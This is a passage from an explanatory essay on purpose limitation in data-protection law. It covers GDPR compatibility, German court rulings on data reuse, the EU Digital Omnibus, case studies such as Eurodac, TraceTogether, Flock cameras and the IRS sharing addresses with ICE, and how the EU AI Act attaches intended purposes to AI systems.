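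The ruling's strictness depends on how one reads the factors. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, a law firm's commentary, describes them as examples and suggests that meeting even one may be enough. That reading would make the test very easy to pass, since most new uses have some link with the old one, and it is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's instruction to consider all the circumstances. The clinic's double-booking scheme has a close link with its original purpose, but a court that considered only that link would ignore what makes the scheme troubling.

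### Ways round the test

The simplest way for an organization to avoid the compatibility test is to ask for fresh consent. Under the ICO's guidance, organizations planning a new use should either check that it is compatible or get specific consent. The consent must be voluntary, which is doubtful if, for example, patients think that refusing will affect their treatment. An organization that asks hundreds of thousands of customers will also get no reply from many of them.

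A new law can also authorize a purpose that would fail the test. Swedish building firms must keep an electronic register of the staff on site so that the tax authorities can check for undeclared work. In a dispute over a construction bill, the client doubted the hours the builder had charged for and asked a court to order disclosure of the register. As Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* explains, the CJEU treated this as a change of purpose that needed a basis in national law. That law must be necessary and proportionate, and must serve one of the public interests listed in the GDPR, such as fair court proceedings. The judge also had to weigh the interests of the workers listed in the register and consider whether coded or partial data would be enough.

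Parliaments can use this route to approve function creep, as Denmark's did in 2005 when it changed the law on the police DNA database. Police data now come under separate EU rules, but those also allow new purposes that a law authorizes. Purpose limitation can force a government to legislate openly, but it does not guarantee that parliament will refuse the new purpose. By Koops's standard, legislating openly may turn creep into something closer to innovation.

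Under the GDPR, reusing data for scientific or historical research, statistics, or archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible with the original purpose, provided that the organization adopts safeguards under Article 89, such as using no more data than it needs and replacing names with codes where it can. PANELFIT's *Purpose compatibility* reports that lawyers still debate whether the organization must also apply the Article 6(4) test.

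The usual justification for this treatment is that researchers want general findings and do not make decisions about the people in their data. The Working Party therefore advised organizations to keep research separate from decisions about individuals. The clinic's researchers could study old records to learn why patients miss appointments, and might conclude that the clinic should open in the evenings, but they should not send the receptionist a list of unreliable patients.

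### Could the state have collected it afresh?

Under the GDPR, the test is how close a new purpose is to the old one. For information from secret police surveillance, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court asks whether the authorities could lawfully have collected it for the new purpose. The court developed this test of "hypothetical re-collection" in an April 2016 judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office's counter-terrorism powers, which included phone tapping, listening devices in homes and covert searches of computers.

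Under the judgment, an authority may generally keep using information as a lead for the same task, to protect the same interests, without new grounds for suspicion. To use the information for something else, or pass it to another authority, the authority needs a law that allows the change. The new purpose must be important enough that the constitution would permit collecting the information for it by comparably intrusive means.

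Suppose police tap a phone to prevent a bombing. They hear the suspect arranging a kidnapping, and then a neighbour boasting that she has cheated on her parking fees. They may use the part about the kidnapping, because they could have tapped a phone to prevent one, but they must ignore the rest because parking fees could never have justified a tap.

The court did not require the authorities to meet every condition for a new phone tap. They do not have to show that the danger is equally immediate, as long as the information gives them a concrete lead on a comparably serious matter. But the court requires them to meet the full threshold again for information from bugged homes and covert computer searches.

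This test can give a different answer from the GDPR's. Using the data to investigate a kidnapping would pass because the crime is serious enough, even if it had no connection with the bombing. Using it to investigate a minor fraud by one of the bombers would fail, despite the closer link to the original investigation. The German test is stricter chiefly because it limits the legislature. A new German law must itself pass the test of hypothetical re-collection, whereas under the GDPR a new law lets an organization avoid the compatibility test as long as the law is proportionate.

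### When better analysis is a new interference

A change of purpose is easier to recognize than a change in what someone can learn from the same data. In February 2023 the German court considered two state laws that allowed the police to analyse their databases automatically. Hesse was already using hessenDATA, a platform based on Palantir software, to search and link its records. Hamburg had a similar law but had not yet used it.

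The court held that automated data analysis interferes with people's right to informational self-determination, separately from the collection of the data. Linking many records can produce knowledge that none of them contained, including about witnesses and victims who are not suspected of anything. The police therefore need a justification for the analysis itself, even if they satisfy the purpose rules for each piece of data.

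The more intrusive the analysis, the stronger that justification must be. The court considered the type and amount of data and the methods that the law allowed. Matching two lists is less intrusive than searching freely for patterns or having software assess how dangerous someone is. The judges said self-learning systems could be more intrusive, partly because people may be unable to trace how such a system reached its result. For the most intrusive forms of analysis, the police must have specific grounds to expect a danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty.

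Both laws set far too few limits to satisfy this requirement. The court declared Hamburg's law void and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

This reasoning addresses the growth in depth that Naarttijärvi found in Swedish surveillance law. It would also apply well to the furniture shop that gave its refund agent a better AI model. The German ruling binds the state, not shops, but a shop that borrowed the idea would treat a much more capable model as a new matter and reconsider the agent's access before installing it. The shop would still have to decide how large an improvement should trigger the review, because the court gave no simple measure.

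### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that it presented as simplification. One amendment would rewrite Article 5(1)(b). At present, research, archiving and statistics are "not considered to be incompatible" with the original purpose. Under the new wording, they would be compatible, independently of Article 6(4). This would end the debate that PANELFIT describes, and an organization with a genuine research purpose would not have to weigh the five factors.

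The effect would depend on what counts as research. The GDPR's operative provisions do not define the term, and the Commission proposed a broad definition. As quoted in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), it covers research that supports innovation, including "technological development and demonstration", and work that applies existing knowledge in novel ways. The work must aim to contribute to society's knowledge and wellbeing and must meet ethical standards, but it may also serve a commercial interest. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, argues that companies could use the research exemption for large-scale commercial activities, including AI development, and that the amendment weakens purpose limitation. The concern is reasonable, because under such a definition the clinic might describe its attendance software as technological development and try to skip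 the test.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has sought to narrow the definition of research. A June 2026 draft of its position, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), requires research to be autonomous and independent, to follow a systematic method and to produce verifiable and transparent results. Private companies could still qualify. The draft also expressly makes the favoured treatment of research subject to safeguards. But where an organization reuses its own data for research, and telling each person would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, it could publish the information instead, which makes objections less likely because some people may never hear about the new use.

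Other parts of the package affect purpose limitation indirectly. The Commission wanted the law to say that information is not personal data for an organization that cannot identify the person. Since purpose limitation applies only to personal data, this could have removed some uses from the rule. The EU's data-protection authorities opposed the change, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council decided to keep the existing definition.

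The most disputed provision concerns AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), from the privacy group that Max Schrems leads, argues that the Council's October text would make it automatically lawful to process personal data "in the context of AI", including decades-old social media messages. Under the more cautious June draft, such processing could count as a company's legitimate interest, one of the GDPR's legal grounds, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned overrode it.

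Even a broad legal ground would not by itself make a new purpose compatible with the old one. Under the June draft, the GDPR's other principles, including purpose limitation, continue to apply. A social network that wanted to train a model on old messages would therefore still be subject to the compatibility test, unless it could present the training as research. This makes the definition of research particularly important for AI companies.

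Wyber, who represents a group that campaigns for researchers and libraries, reports that the European Parliament is divided over whether developing and testing AI can be scientific research. Some members want the law to confirm that it can, while others want to exclude it. Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, the two members in charge of the file, largely kept the Commission's definition of scientific research in their joint draft of June 2026, but have since proposed opposing versions. Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development. Kaljurand's covers only autonomous work in the public interest and drops the sentence about commercial interests.

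EU leaders had asked for agreement on the package by the end of 2026. The Council agreed on its position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until Parliament has agreed on its own position. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* still described the negotiations as upcoming on 27 November. The GDPR's existing wording remains in force for now.

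## Have purpose limits held in practice?

Purpose limits have held in some systems and not in others, but nobody knows the proportion. Researchers and journalists write far more about systems that outgrow their purpose than about those that keep to it, which are less newsworthy. Many extensions have also been lawful, so not every extension is a breach. The known cases still let us compare what each limit consisted of, who could lift it and what happened when somebody tried.

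### Asylum fingerprints

Eurodac began operating in January 2003 to help apply the EU's Dublin rules, which make a single member state responsible for each asylum claim, often the one where the applicant first entered. Officials took applicants' fingerprints and compared them centrally to see whether another country had already registered the same person. The founding regulation, adopted in 2000, allowed them to process the data only for applying the Dublin rules.

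In 2013 the EU rewrote the Eurodac regulation to give police access to the database. EU Migration Law Blog's *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database* explains that national forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, could now consult the fingerprints to prevent, detect and investigate serious crimes, under conditions that included searching other databases first. The system kept an asylum applicant's record for ten years, and the records of people granted refugee status stayed open to police searches for another three. The EU's data-protection supervisor had objected in 2012 that the Commission had not shown why it should single out asylum seekers.

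The EU replaced the Eurodac regulation again in May 2024. The new purposes include identifying people who are staying in the EU illegally, as the title of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) states. Peers (2024), a professor of EU law, also lists general support for the asylum system and help with resettling refugees. Since the regulation began to apply in June 2026, officials have collected facial images as well as fingerprints, and the minimum age for fingerprinting has dropped from 14 to six. When people are caught crossing a border irregularly, officials now keep their records for five years instead of 18 months. Jacob (2025), in *Managing migration through data*, expects Eurodac to become the "operational backbone" of EU migration management.

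The limit was in legislation from the start, and it failed because the legislators who wrote it could replace it. They did so in public, which counts in their favour by Koops's standard. But asylum seekers cannot vote for the people who decide how their fingerprints are used. The foreigners covered by the Swedish surveillance act of 1973 had no vote either, and in both cases it was convenient to introduce the power over outsiders first.

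### A contact-tracing promise

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones running the app, and later small tokens for people without phones, exchanged Bluetooth signals and kept a list of encounters. The minister in charge told parliament that neither the app nor the token tracked location, and that each device encrypted its data and erased it after 25 days (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). Ministers had also promised, from at least mid-2020, that the data would be used only to trace Covid-19 contacts.

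In January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Tan answered for the home affairs ministry that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) empowered them to obtain any data for a criminal investigation (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*, 2021). The next day Balakrishnan admitted, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC". The government changed the app's privacy statement, and Giam, an opposition member, published the old and new versions in *TraceTogether and police investigations*.

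The app's design gave some protection even then. Because records of encounters stayed on each person's device, the police could not browse everybody's contacts and had to order a particular person to hand over a phone or token. Records older than 25 days had already been deleted. But the design could not stop the police from using a general power, and nobody had exempted the app from it.

Singapore's government apologized within days. In *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), its Smart Nation and Digital Government Office acknowledged "our error" in not having told people that the Criminal Procedure Code applied to the data. In February, Parliament took up an urgent bill that restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual crimes. The bill made other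 uses of the data a crime.

This law extended the use of the data beyond what ministers had promised, but it also took away most of the access that the police already had. The Workers' Party (2021), the main opposition, asked why nobody in government had corrected the promise in all those months. The police had used the data in one murder investigation. When the government shut the system down in 2023, it said it had deleted everything except the data from that case.

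### Number-plate cameras

Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that photograph passing cars and read their number plates. Towns generally buy them to find stolen cars and people suspected of local crimes. A police force can share its cameras with other forces on the network, so an officer in Texas may be able to search cameras in Illinois for a car. The officer must type in a reason for each search.

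In May 2025 the news site 404 Media obtained logs of these searches and found that local police had made thousands for immigration-related reasons, some as favours to federal agents who had no contract with Flock. That month it reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had ended a pregnancy at home. The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her safety. Illinois forbids using its plate data for immigration enforcement or abortion cases, but in August 2025 an audit by its secretary of state found that US Customs and Border Protection had access to cameras there. Flock then paused its pilot projects with federal agencies.

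No parliament approved this expansion, and many town councils learned of it from the press. It happened through sharing settings and individual officers' requests, each of which took very little effort. The field for entering a reason did not prevent any of the searches, since an officer could type almost anything and the search would run. It was useful afterwards because journalists and auditors could count the entries.

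Many of Flock's customers then ended their contracts. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) cites an American Civil Liberties Union count of more than 55 localities that did so in the year to July 2026 over federal immigration officials' access to the data. Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles police let their contract lapse that July while seeking better protection for the data. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites a count by Secure Justice, an Oakland group that campaigns against surveillance, of 214 cities and counties that had dropped the company from 2021 to the end of August 2026, 90 of them in August alone.

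Cancelling a Flock contract is a clumsy way to enforce a purpose limit, because the town loses searches for stolen cars along with the immigration searches. It also cannot take back results that other police forces have already seen. Its residents still pass the next town's cameras, and Flock has thousands of other customers. But the town can at least turn off the cameras it pays for, while asylum seekers and taxpayers have no such control over the databases that hold their details.

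### Tax and health records

In the 1970s, after the Watergate scandal exposed how President Nixon's administration had abused tax returns, the US Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from giving taxpayers' information to other agencies except on strict conditions. One exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address, and only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information. They may use it only for that case.

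In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information under this exception with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289, all to a single ICE employee. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that the IRS released most of them after matching a name and a taxpayer number. Its only check on the address ICE had supplied was that the field contained five or nine digits that could pass for a postcode. Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* quotes a judge's ruling that "Don't Care 12345" would have been enough.

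The courts did not object to the agreement's purpose. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the agreement itself was probably lawful, because the statute allows the IRS to disclose addresses for criminal investigations. The organizations that sued argued that Congress never meant the exception to supply addresses on a mass scale. The judges replied that the text contained no such limit and that they would not add one.

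In September the same court ruled against how the IRS had carried out the agreement. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The IRS had not required a real address or limited the information to officials working on the cases. The court upheld an order blocking further disclosures and, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026), warned that officials who wilfully broke the law could face criminal penalties. A court in Massachusetts had separately forbidden ICE to use the addresses it already had. The government appealed against that order too.

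This was closer to safeguard rollback than to a change of purpose. The exception for criminal investigations had existed for decades, but it was meant for requests about a named suspect. Once software could match a million names in a batch, the checks that had kept the exception narrow became a formality. A judge could restore them only because Congress had written them into law.

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had a weaker limit on the use of patients' records. The government had long assured patients that it would not use their records for immigration enforcement, but that assurance was mainly a matter of policy. In June 2025, according to the states that later sued, health officials secretly transferred patients' records to the Department of Homeland Security. A formal agreement in July gave ICE access to databases covering more than 78 million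 people.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* recounts the court case. In August Judge Vince Chhabria found that the sharing was not categorically unlawful, since several federal statutes seemed to permit it and some seemed to require it. But patients, doctors and states had relied on the old policy, so the agencies had to think the change through before making it. The judge blocked the use of the suing states' data until they did. The agencies gave their reasons by late November. In December Chhabria accepted them for basic details such as names and home addresses, but allowed nothing further because the agencies had not explained what else they needed or why.

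Even this narrower limit did not hold. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that within weeks health officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and another file that included US citizens. ICE passed data on to Palantir. In July, while trying to share data from states that had not sued, health officials sent ICE the file on millions of people again. ICE deleted it, searched more widely the next day and found that half a dozen of its staff still had copies of the January version. An ICE official told the court that it was hard to be sure they had found every variation of the file. Palantir has confirmed that the data was purged on the government's instructions.

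Chhabria suspended the sharing of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement in May, after officials admitted to the January transfers. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that by September the judge was unsure how the order should apply to people who had come to the US as children and had temporary protection from deportation, and told the two sides to agree on its scope. Carelessness caused some of the trouble, but so did a limit that depended on immigration categories the databases did not record cleanly.

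### Motorway tolls

Germany has charged trucks for using its motorways since January 2005. Units in the cab record the route by satellite, and gantries over the road photograph vehicles to catch drivers who have not paid, so the system collects a lot of data that could be useful in criminal investigations. The toll law at the time allowed the authorities to use this data only for the purposes of that law. A further sentence, quoted in a Bundestag research paper, prohibited transferring, using or seizing the data under any other legislation.

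Politicians soon wanted to lift this restriction. After the murder of an 18-year-old schoolgirl, there were public calls to give investigators access to the toll data, according to *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*, an interview with a board member of the Humanistische Union, a civil-liberties group. The federal interior minister also announced a bill to lift the restriction. The group's *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* objected that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that the data would not be passed on to others. The minister's plan failed, and the new toll act that replaced the old one in 2011 kept the restriction.

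The limit has changed slightly. One amending bill clarified that officials could use toll data for statistics and as evidence against drivers who had not paid. Another, in 2023, provided for the use of pseudonymised toll data. Neither gave the police access. BGL's *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße* (2026) shows that in July 2026 the hauliers' association was still lobbying for permission to use the data in checks on cabotage, the domestic deliveries that foreign trucks make inside Germany. This suggests that transport inspectors did not yet have access to the data either.

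Twenty years of toll records probably contained evidence that would have helped to solve a murder, but the bar kept police from looking at it. German legislators have so far decided that the bar is worth keeping despite such losses, although each serious crime near a motorway gives someone a reason to ask them to reconsider.

### What made the difference

Putting a limit in legislation helps, but it was not enough for Eurodac. The German toll law and the first Eurodac regulation both restricted the data to one purpose, and either legislature could have lifted its restriction at any time, but only the EU did. Politics probably explains much of the difference. German drivers vote and hauliers have a lobby, whereas the people in Eurodac had neither. It may also have mattered that the German parliament had made the restriction a condition of introducing the toll, so lifting it would have looked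 like breaking a bargain.

Police powers are usually general, and a limit written in one place does not remove them elsewhere. The drafters of Germany's toll law anticipated this and explicitly excluded the use of other legislation. Singapore's ministers gave their assurance without checking whether the police already had a power that contradicted it. Anyone writing a limit should look for existing powers that could override it.

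Concrete conditions were also easier to enforce than a statement of purpose. In the IRS case, the judges would not rule that a mass request was outside the spirit of the exception, but they readily found that "Unknown Address" was not an address. Applying such a condition does not require judging how close one purpose is to another, which is the difficult part of the European compatibility test. An agency can still evade the condition by filling in the form properly. ICE could return with real addresses and the names of the investigators, but doing so for 1.28 million people would take a great deal of work, which limits the scale of such requests.

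System design protected purpose limits best when it deleted data or kept it scattered. Once phones had erased their TraceTogether encounter records, no later government could search those records. Flock's network instead let any officer with a login search distant cameras, and a search for immigration purposes took no more effort than a search for a stolen car.

Outside enforcers stopped some of the extensions, but only after they had happened. By the time a judge blocked the IRS policy, ICE already had the 47,289 addresses. The appeals court said that unlawful disclosures would be "difficult or impossible to remedy". The six cases, from three continents, differ in too many other ways to show which of these factors matters most. They suggest that a limit is more likely to survive when several of the factors work together.

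### Fines, and deleting the model

Regulators also punish companies that use data for a purpose they did not disclose. Between 2013 and 2019 Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, for example by texting them a login code. More than 140 million people supplied a phone number or email address, and Twitter let advertisers use this information to target ads at them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department charged the company with deceiving its users and breaking a 2011 order about its privacy practices. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million. It also had to tell users what had happened, let them secure their accounts without a phone number, and stop profiting from the data it had obtained deceptively.

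The purpose was unusually clear in this case because people had given their phone numbers for one stated reason. The penalty equaled about 18 days of Twitter's 2019 advertising revenue. The phone numbers can only have accounted for a fraction of that revenue, so the fine may well have exceeded what Twitter gained from using them, but nobody outside the company could easily tell.

A fine also lets the company keep whatever it has built from the data. The FTC addressed this in its case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The company took millions of faces from its users' photos, combined them with public datasets and trained face-recognition software, which it sold to businesses. It had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they switched the feature on, but for most of them the feature was already on and they could not turn it off.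 Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the face data of users who had not consented and any models or algorithms it had developed with their photos.

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook profiles, and has used it several times since Everalbum. In 2022 it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, delete algorithms derived from the data of children who had used its diet app without their parents' permission. In 2023 it required Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, to delete models derived from customers' private videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. Later that year it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the models behind a face-recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The WW case was about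 consent and the Rite Aid case was about accuracy. Only the Ring case closely resembles Everalbum, because customers had bought cameras to protect their homes and the company had used the footage to train its software.

Deletion suits function creep better than a fine does because it removes the reward for misusing data. It works only if someone can establish which data went into which model, and companies do not always keep that record. It can also come too late. When the Everalbum settlement became public, the company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a new model trained without the users' photos, so the product it lost was one it had already replaced. The Medicaid files show how hard it is to find every copy of an ordinary dataset, let alone everything derived from one.

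The American cases are limited in another way, because the US has no general rule against using data for a new purpose and the FTC mostly relies on its power to punish deception. It could act against Twitter because Twitter had told people what their phone numbers were for. A company that says it may use phone numbers "to improve and promote our services" doesn't deceive anyone when it uses them to sell advertising.

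### How vague, and how often punished

Studies of stated purposes suggest that many are too vague to enforce. *On Compliance of Cookie Purposes with the Purpose Specification Principle* (2020), by Fouad, Santos and colleagues, examined some 20,000 third-party cookies, the small files that let outside companies recognize a visitor to a website. It checked whether the relevant cookie policy described each cookie's purpose in a way that met European standards. In 95% of cases the policy did not, often because it never mentioned the cookie.

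*Consistency Analysis of Data-Usage Purposes in Mobile Apps* (Bui, Yao and colleagues, 2021) used a program to compare the purposes stated in Android apps' privacy policies with the purposes inferred from the data the apps sent out. Across about 23,000 apps, some 18% of the policies contradicted themselves, and about 70% of the apps had at least one data flow that did not match the policy. The 70% figure is rough, because inferring a purpose from network traffic will sometimes give the wrong answer. Both studies also concern a part of the economy that depends on advertising, where one would expect the worst results, so a clinic or a toll operator might do much better.

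Penalties are rare. The privacy group noyb, which campaigns for tougher enforcement, calculated in early 2025 that only about 1.3% of the cases before EU data-protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 had ended in a fine. That figure covers every kind of GDPR case, including many that are trivial or end with the company fixing the problem, so the rate for purpose breaches alone could be higher or lower. Fines for purpose breaches also vary enormously in size. Belgium's first GDPR fine, in 2019, was €2,000, for a mayor who had used residents' email addresses from a planning matter to send them election advertising.

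Any such rate leaves out the breaches that nobody notices. Routine checks comparing the use of data with its purpose detected none of the breaches described here. A hacker alerted Digi to its forgotten database, Twitter disclosed its own practice, reporters went through the logs of Flock searches, and what Singapore's police could do came out only after a question in parliament.

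## Can a purpose limit attach to an AI model or system instead of to data?

Purpose limitation applies to personal data, and a trained AI model may not contain any. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until they capture patterns in the data. If the developer takes enough care, nobody can identify a particular person from those numbers, and the GDPR no longer covers them. US regulators were able to make Everalbum delete its face-recognition models because the company had misled its users. In Europe, a developer who hasn't misled anyone can generally pass an anonymous model to someone who will use it for a quite different purpose.

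### A depression detector

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, call this one of the most severe loopholes in AI regulation. In their main example, a research group at a public university hospital trains a model to detect conditions such as depression from a person's voice, using speech recordings and anonymized medical records that psychiatric patients volunteered. Many patients would agree to this because it could improve diagnosis. But the group could sell the model to an insurer, which could run it on calls to its hotline. The model could also reach a company that builds software to evaluate job interviews, where it could mark down applicants who sound depressed.

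The GDPR applies when the hospital collects the recordings, because they are personal data. It doesn't restrict the hospital from selling the finished model, because the model is anonymous. It applies again when the company runs the model on an applicant's voice, but this time the personal data being processed is the applicant's.

The compatibility test therefore misses the change from medicine to hiring. The company never holds the patients' data, and it collected the applicant's voice to assess the applicant. It would still need a legal ground, often consent, for inferring something about a person's health. But an applicant who refuses consent may not get an interview. The company could also build the detector into a larger scoring program, so that the estimate of depression never appears in anyone's file.

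The hospital could cause the same problem by sharing its anonymized recordings, because an insurer could train its own model on them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a large medical research database that shared anonymized datasets with insurance companies.

In both cases, most of the people at risk did not supply the data. A patient who volunteers a recording helps build a tool that can be used to guess at the mental health of anyone whose voice has been recorded. The patient has no reason to complain, and the applicant may never learn that the tool exists. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that regulators should control who may hold and pass on such a model, instead of waiting for somebody to misuse it.

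### What a limit on models would require

Their proposal has two rules. The first would allow people to train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second would require developers to prove what those purposes were before training a model on a dataset, and then to keep to them. Both rules would apply even if the data and the model were anonymous.

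As worded, the rules allow only the original purposes, but elsewhere Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier refer to compatible purposes, as the GDPR does. A hospital that wanted to use the detector to decide which crisis-line callers to answer first would probably need the looser version.

Before training, the hospital, as developer, would have to state the model's purpose and check that it matched the purpose of the data. If it had obtained anonymized data from someone else, it would have to trace their source, a duty that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call "backward accountability". It would also have to assess how others might reuse the model, including in ways the hospital did not intend.

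If that assessment found a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, the hospital would have to register the model with a supervisory authority, which would list it in a public database. The hospital could not publish the model's weights until the authority approved. The authority could instead require "hosted access", under which outsiders send requests to the model on the hospital's servers and never receive a copy.

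Each party in the chain would be responsible for its own actions. The hospital would have to state a purpose that fitted the data and sell the model only to buyers with the same purpose. The recruitment company would be responsible for using the model to screen applicants, even if it had bought it third-hand. Under hosted access, the hospital could also be held accountable for which users it admitted.

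Under the GDPR, the original purpose protects fewer and fewer records as new customers replace old ones. A purpose limit attached to the model would fix this weakness because it would stay with the model through any number of sales and mergers. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would also require models and anonymized datasets from research to remain in research. The GDPR's test for new purposes favours research, so an organization could otherwise use this exemption to build a model and then sell it to an insurer. More projects would qualify for the exemption if the EU adopted the Commission's broad definition of research.

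Enforcement would be difficult. A recruitment company has no reason to reveal which models its software contains, and an applicant cannot tell from a rejection letter. Developers would also assess the risks of their own models, much as organizations now judge for themselves whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticize this self-assessment under the GDPR, and it is partly why they want a public register.

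### Models with no single purpose

These rules suit the depression detector because it does one thing. The model behind a chatbot can draft a letter, write software or rank CVs, and its developer trained it on text that people wrote for all sorts of reasons. We can't work out whether a model may summarize contracts from someone's reason for posting a lasagne recipe. Read literally, the first rule would probably forbid such a model altogether, but it would allow almost any use if the developer could choose a purpose like "assisting users".

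Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier deal with such models mostly through procedure. They expect developers would regularly have to register exceptionally large models, because these allow so many high-risk uses. A developer that provides hosted access could then allow some applications and refuse others. They also argue that a stated purpose need not prevent open publication, since it restricts what people do with a model, not who may have a copy. They respond to the older complaint that purpose limits hinder unexpected discoveries by arguing that people will share data more willingly if they trust that the results will not be used for other purposes.

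This would give regulators some control over a general-purpose model, but it would not establish what the model is for. In the abstract of the 2025 version of their paper, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that with today's powerful models, purpose limitation is "often impossible to enforce", and they take this as a reason to update the principle. It may be a better reason to attach the purpose to something narrower than the model, such as a hospital's appointment assistant, which has a purpose even if the underlying model has none.

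### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, attaches purposes to AI systems in roughly this way. It works largely like product-safety law. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of products such as machinery, and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review, Annex III covers employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

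Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use that the provider (usually the system's maker) has in mind, including the context and conditions of that use. The evidence for it comes from the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation.

The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the intended purpose that one could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. For example, a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants can foresee that some managers will use it to choose whom to make redundant. The provider of a high-risk system has to consider such misuse when managing the system's risks. But Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under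 EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a misuse does not become part of the intended purpose just because the provider could foresee it.

The Act's high-risk rules can also cover systems with no single purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the system. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may be hard to rebut because many providers promote their products for human resources or public-sector decisions. The guidelines were a draft for consultation, and even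 the final version will not bind the courts.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider that describes its system broadly takes on more duties, so it has a reason to say exactly what the system is not for. The GDPR creates the opposite incentive, because an organization that describes its purpose broadly has more freedom later.

The Act also places duties on deployers, the organizations that use AI systems in their work. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for using it, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. If following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. A company that bought the ranking tool for job applications would break the first duty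 if it used the tool for redundancies against the provider's instructions.

### From office assistant to recruiter

Article 25 covers customers who turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of an employer whose staff use Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs, and supposes that Microsoft's policy forbids this. The employer would then become the provider of a high-risk system. A lawyer quoted in the article says these provisions could be a "massive time bomb" because companies may not notice that they have become providers.

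Suppose a haulage firm buys an AI office assistant whose maker rules out use in recruitment in all its materials. Someone in personnel uses it to put CVs into a standard format, a use that might fall under one of the Act's exceptions for minor tasks. A month later the assistant is summarizing the CVs, and by spring it ranks the applicants and the firm interviews the top ten. The firm has now changed the system's purpose to filtering job applicants, which is a high-risk use, without changing the software.

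The firm now has the duties of a provider. It must prepare technical documentation, run a quality-management system and carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The maker is no longer the provider of that system, but it would normally still have to help. Since July 2026, this help has had to include adequate documentation, a list of known limitations and failures, and access for testing, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. But a maker that has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk does not have to provide any of this help.

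The haulage firm would have to document a model it cannot inspect, with no right to help from the company that built it. It would probably have to stop ranking applicants, so in practice Article 25 can work much like a ban on the new purpose. If the maker's brochure had promoted the system for recruitment, the system would have been high-risk from the start, and the maker would have had the provider's duties, leaving the firm with only a deployer's.

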